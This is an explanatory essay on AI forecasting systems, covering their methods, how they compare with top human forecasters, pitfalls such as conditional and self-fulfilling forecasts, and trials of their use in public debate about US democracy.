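Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says the Cups are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Even so, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew the view he had held a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The repeated high finishes by several firms' bots support that change of mind better than any single win does.

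### How the leading systems work

The firms disclose only part of their methods. Cassi's system finds and filters news much as the Berkeley one did, and several models then make forecasts. Another model reads the reasoning behind those forecasts and decides the final probability, whereas the Berkeley system averaged its forecasts.

FutureSearch uses several AI agents to research a question. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, told The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that more than 80% of the work is establishing facts about the present. The company keeps secret how it turns those facts into a probability. He estimates that a forecast costs a dollar or two, though Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for one on whether the rate of common colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human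 superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

Mantic has published an experiment that combined Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and an open model that it trained further on forecasting. Alone, the trained model was about as good as Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic included it because its errors differed from those of the other models, which is also why the Berkeley system improved the crowd's forecast. Metaculus notes that Mantic had not used this combination in live tournaments. Preseen has disclosed less, but de Neufville describes its agent reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents and following Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

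In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with such scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added as much as roughly nine months of model progress. That estimate is probably somewhat high because it is based on the top finishers, some of whom were lucky. On the other hand, the plain bot also had news articles and averaged five forecasts, so the comparison leaves out what those features add.

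Scaffolds used to matter less. Metaculus's plain bots came first in early 2025 and second in the following quarter, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* suggests this is because scaffold design makes more of the difference once nearly everyone uses a leading model. Among the 39 developers who answered, prize winners' bots made about 28 language model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others. Many winners also kept their forecasts within set limits, which protects a bot from very bad log scores when it misreads a question and is nearly certain of the wrong answer. These are correlations in a small survey, and skilled developers may do more of everything.

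Some firms point to trading profits as further evidence. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from the firms themselves, which sell forecasts. Profits also depend on more than accuracy. Schwarz says that most AI systems making money on the prediction market Polymarket exploit small price differences or react quickly to news, and that his own company's profits fluctuate too wildly to be good evidence.

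### Is there room above the best humans?

If bots have caught up with the best human forecasters, they may soon pass them by a wide margin or stay near the same level. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly teams that use simple automated tools. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they say that many events have a high "irreducible error" because chance plays a large part in them, and that people are already close to this limit.

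Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, also expects AI to have little room to improve on the best human forecasters. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* recounts that in the study, markets with money at stake barely beat polls or very simple statistical models. Their typical error was only 3% smaller for American football and baseball, and 6% smaller for film revenues. Reeves concludes that most forecasting is like predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become slightly superhuman at it over the next few years. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks forecasting is an exception, and that AI will far surpass people at most other tasks.

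Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than top humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results unpredictable. In the 2010 data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time. Metaculus's Pros beat that guess by 0.13 on their questions, so they removed about three times as much uncertainty. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about sport. They checked games between strong and weak teams separately and found that the markets' advantage was still small.

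Alexander's figure of 0.13 shows that the limit for football does not apply to world events. But it is little help in estimating how much better than the Pros a forecaster could be, because many questions about world events have lopsided odds that even a simple method would get right.

To estimate that room, Alexander uses a scale on which the best bots score about 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He makes three guesses at the highest score AI could reach:

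- **56**, if AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study.
- **65**, if it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, improved on ordinary professionals.
- **85**, if the best forecasters are as far from perfection as the best human chess players, whom he puts about three pawns short of it.

By his own rough estimate, if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to events that later happened, these forecasters would on average give them 54%, 56% and 62%.

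Brier scores make the gains easier to compare with earlier results. If a calibrated forecaster's answers to such 50% questions have variance *v* around 50%, the average forecast for events that happen is 0.5 + 2*v*, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 − *v*. Alexander's low estimate implies an improvement of 0.02 over the market on these questions, and his high estimate 0.06. The Berkeley system trailed its crowd by 0.03.

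The size of the low estimate comes from Reeves's own study, so it is hard to distinguish from the "slightly superhuman" performance that Reeves expects. Alexander and Reeves disagree about the higher estimates, which are based on analogies with a star team and with chess. The 2026 tournament scores cannot settle this disagreement, because bots would roughly match the Pros at some point on either view. Alexander expects the answer to become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two, as the bots either level off or keep improving.

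## Would accurate AI forecasts improve public debate and policy?

Scott Alexander argues that AI forecasters would be useful even if they never surpassed the best human forecasters, because hardly anyone can get a forecast from those people. A client has to find superforecasters, agree with them on what the question means, wait weeks for an answer and pay perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A bot answers in minutes for a few dollars, so a reader could check a claim in the news while reading it.

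Such a reader gets reasons as well as a probability, as in the common-cold forecast he got from FutureSearch. He asked for it because some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. The system gave a 7% chance that US colds would halve by 2040, noting that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that 50 years of work have produced no vaccine. It added that the project's own plan puts products at least five to seven years away, and that people may not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness. The US also does not routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to prove that the rate had halved.

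Preseen's system and a human superforecaster closely agreed with the forecast, which suggests that it is not a quirk of one system, but all three could have relied on the same public information and shared its gaps. Even the outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was a good forecast. If colds do not halve, that result will only slightly favor a forecast of 7% over one of 20%, since the first implies a 93% chance of it and the second 80%. Any trust in the 7% has to rest on the system's record on other questions, most of which resolve within months.

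### A neutral source of probabilities

Phan and colleagues proposed building forecasts into chatbots and showing them beside social media posts and news stories. For example, an article about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would show the probability that the bill would become law. They hoped that a "neutral intelligent third party" would temper people who push extreme positions, and compared the possible benefit to that of Wikipedia.

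Alexander expects the public to see a machine as less partisan than a pundit. He also thinks people would accept an 11% chance from a machine, though they find the same number falsely precise from a person. A well-known AI forecaster would help too. Few people know what a superforecaster is, but an AI could earn a reputation like Nate Silver's and, unlike Silver, answer everyone's questions.

It is easier to make an AI forecaster look neutral than to make it neutral. Alexander himself warns that a company or government might bias a forecaster deliberately, or that the training data might bias it without anyone noticing. When AIs disagree, he would consult a prediction market in which they bet against one another, because a biased AI should lose money.

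In May 2026, an author at FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, proposed that AIs collaborate on forecasts instead of betting. Bets reward only accuracy, so traders have no reason to explain themselves, and many repeat the same shallow research. Under the proposal, AIs would divide a hard question among themselves, as a research team would, and store their findings for later forecasts. Readers could trace each claim to its source and see which searches for contrary evidence had found nothing. Grants and open code would guard against bias, as traders' financial stakes do in a market. The results would be public because people committed to a bad plan rarely look for evidence against it.

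The author tried parts of this proposal on 12 broad questions about the future of AI. Software turned them into questions precise enough to forecast, the author picked 36, and a model split each into ten research tasks. The author then completed the five most interesting. Some of the questions were insightful, though at least one probably had too early a deadline. The trial shows that models can do much of this work, at least on examples a person selected. The proposal also depends on the results changing sceptical readers' minds, which the trial did not test.

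### Why good forecasts go unused

A professional adviser on long-term strategy argued in May 2026 that price was never the main obstacle to using forecasts. If that is right, low prices will matter little. Organisations have long been able to get well-calibrated forecasts, yet few use them, and Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, set up a forecasting operation and then disbanded it. The adviser lists several common explanations: powerful people may not want anyone to track how good their judgment is, a good average record means little to someone making a single high-stakes decision, and published questions seldom match an organisation's own problems. For example, during the bidding war for the media company Warner, traders bet on who would win, but a shareholder such as BlackRock cared more about how the deal would affect the share price and the industry.

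Even a relevant forecast changes a decision only if it moves the estimated probability across the threshold for acting. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it saves money on average when the chance of the loss is above 10%. Correcting the estimate from 12% to 8% would therefore change the decision, but a larger correction from 30% to 45% would not.

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, agrees that using forecasts may be harder than producing them. A decision maker needs to know why an event is likely, what would make it less likely and how the alternatives compare. He thinks AI can supply this because it can answer detailed questions faster and more cheaply than a panel of people. The strategy adviser doubts that answers are enough, and thinks people act on a picture of the situation that they have helped to build. The adviser therefore proposes a tool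 in which decision makers map the forces at work and list possible actions, and AI forecasts test each action. (Advisers of this kind earn their living by helping clients build such pictures.)

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, has a similar worry. He compares using an AI forecast to having a chatbot write an essay, which may produce an excellent text but skips the thinking that drafting requires. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Someone who only looks up a probability would probably not get that benefit. However, few people enter tournaments, and most readers would have no forecast without a machine's.

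Someone must also choose the question. Hatch, whose firm Good Judgment sells human forecasts and is building AI tools for writing questions, warns that forecasting without good questions is a parlour game and that no leaderboard measures how well questions are chosen. Although the FutureSearch experiment suggests that models can help draft questions, users still have to tell them what matters.

Finally, people can ignore an answer they dislike, as Alexander admits he did. He asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, which his own movement had committed money and energy to pursuing. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. He stayed hopeful because he thought the bots were not good at forecasting this kind of event, but he conceded that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to trust them. He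 is pessimistic about quick effects on politics, since governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, but he hopes AIs will slowly earn trust through years of accurate forecasts.

His response to the treaty forecast is partly reasonable. Campaigning could still be worthwhile at a 1% chance, depending on how much it raises that chance and how much good the treaty would do. To advise him, a bot would have to compare the treaty's chances with and without the campaign.

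### How an accurate forecast can mislead

That comparison calls for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer them. Users can easily mistake them for statements about cause and effect, and Alexander gives an example. Democrats choosing a presidential candidate ask for each one's chance of winning as the nominee, and the bot gives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez 90% and Gavin Newsom 50%. The bot may have reasoned that the party would nominate a socialist mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republican president and elect almost any Democrat. These invented figures would produce its answers:

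| Nominee | Chance of a crisis, given this nominee | Chance of winning in a crisis | Chance of winning without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| Newsom | 8% | 96% | 46% |

Her overall chance of winning is 0.92 × 94% + 0.08 × 44%, or 90%, and his is 0.08 × 96% + 0.92 × 46%, or 50%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, yet Newsom's chance is two points higher than hers in either economy. If a crisis had a 50% chance of happening and the party chose without regard to it, his chance would be 71% and hers 69%. A party that chose the candidate with the higher conditional forecast would therefore pick the weaker one.

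In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes a possible remedy that he discussed with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute. A bot can make a forecast for every combination of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the choice. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for a bot. The remedy fails if the list of conditions omits one that matters. At least one company tries something like it, but nobody has studied how well it works.

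Such a study is difficult because researchers cannot rerun history. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. AIs are still weak even at ordinary conditional forecasts. In a test about a year earlier, the institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on standard questions. The researchers Alexander spoke with thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts but expected gradual improvement.

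A published forecast can also change the event it predicts, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts can become self-fulfilling. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of success if its supporters keep working and a 1% chance if they give up. If a bot publishes 10%, they keep working and the forecast is right. If it publishes 1%, they give up and that forecast is right too. The second forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.0099 against 0.09, because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Accuracy scores therefore don't measure which forecast was better for the world. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. He raises this as a concern about power, because some of the world's largest companies control these systems.

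Phan and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and suggest that a better interface could reduce it. The public trust that Alexander counts as an advantage would make this problem worse, because people who readily accept an accurate forecast of 11% would also accept an inaccurate one.

If many people rely on similar models, they will also make the same mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues, who showed that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while making the crowd's combined judgment worse. A formula explains how. If *n* people's errors each have variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has variance

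*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

If 100 people make independent errors, each with variance *σ*², the error variance of their average is 0.01*σ*². Suppose AI advice cuts each person's error variance by 30% but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The error variance of the average is then 0.7 × 0.505*σ*², or about 0.35*σ*². That is 35 times as large, even though each person has become more accurate. Real crowds would lose less, since people who read the same news already share some errors.

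The same applies to groups of AIs. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. Giving each agent different evidence also reduced herding.

### Distant and unprecedented events

The argument so far depends on the forecasts being accurate, and tournament results support this mainly for events a few months away. Alexander would trust a bot on the next election or on whether two countries will go to war within a year. He is less sure that a bot would predict the effects of mass immigration on Western society over decades better than the people he already trusts.

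Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. That miss proves little by itself, since events with a 5% chance do happen, and some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

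The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* publishes weekly AI forecasts of the probability of catastrophes, including ones involving AI, biology and cyberattacks. Several models search the web, and each gives its estimates with a short rationale and its main sources. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute cites the models' accuracy on ForecastBench as support for the method, but accuracy on that benchmark's share-price and prediction-market questions is weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophes, which are too rare to provide much of a test. The estimates could still help public debate by giving people a common starting point and letting them say where they disagree.

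### A trial on American democracy

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) is the most complete example of public use of AI forecasts. The group surveys political scientists about the state of US democracy. In July 2026 it compared their forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

On 38 questions about 2027–2028, the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecasts had a correlation of 0.88. On 26 questions about 2025–2026 the correlation was only 0.30, largely because the AI systems often judged that the event had already happened. These were six of the disputed cases:

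| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Bright Line Watch or Metaculus decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | It had happened |
| Agency gives a firm $100m after a $1m payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | It had happened |
| State loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Evidence insufficient |
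| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Evidence insufficient |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic indicator | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Evidence insufficient |
| Official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Evidence insufficient |

In the first case, Preseen and FutureSearch had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. In the second, FutureSearch cited a no-bid contract that the Department of Homeland Security awarded to the prison company GEO Group after the company had given $1 million to a political committee linked to President Trump. Metaculus resolved both questions as "yes". The two systems also cited past mergers relevant to another question, which Metaculus annulled after finding that its wording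 misstated how the government reviews mergers. This partly answers Hatch, since the systems' research exposed a badly written question.

The AI systems were most useful here for researching recent events, but a person still had to check their claims, and four failed the check. The systems also did not simply repeat one another's errors. Their probabilities on the state law ranged from 5% to 98%.

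Bright Line Watch also asked what would follow if certain attacks on democratic norms took place. For an investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat, it multiplied the chance of an announcement by the chance that prosecutors would then file charges. The combined probability was 39% for the experts, 34% for Preseen and 36% for FutureSearch. But in one written rationale, FutureSearch's system did not assume that the event had happened, which is a basic error in a conditional forecast.

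The comparison could not yet show who forecasts best because most of the questions were still open. The forecasts were also made on different days. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's to 16 June and the crowd's to 11 August. The known effect of the AI forecasts was to correct the status of three questions, and the project did not test whether the forecasts changed what voters or officials did.

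### Do people forecast and decide better with AI?

Controlled trials have tested whether AI helps people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One group's assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another group's was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. The control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. One question distorted the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the superforecaster-style assistant and 29% for the overconfident one.

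The deliberately bad adviser helped a surprising amount. People may have discounted its overconfidence and used its information, or the conversation may have made them think harder. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that the trial does not isolate the cause. The control group also had an AI, so the gains are from strong assistance relative to weak assistance, not relative to none.

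Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on who is combining what. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) scored people with AI assistance against a real-money prediction market. The users' abilities predicted success better than the model's test scores did. The author presents the study as a pilot for a larger trial because several of its groups were small.

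*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined predictions that people and AI models had made separately in a tournament on the success of new ventures. No pairing of a person with a model did better than the best model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Berkeley test, by contrast, a weaker AI improved the forecasts of a stronger human crowd because their errors differed. The venture study did not test people and AI working together on a forecast.

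All these trials measured forecasts, and none tested whether officials or voters made better decisions when given AI forecasts, so we lack evidence that such forecasts improve policy. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes the closest result, a bakery study in which AI support made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, possibly because the bakery stocked closer to the forecast and ran out more often. If a lost sale costs more than an unsold loaf, a shop should bake more than it expects to sell, even when its forecast is accurate.
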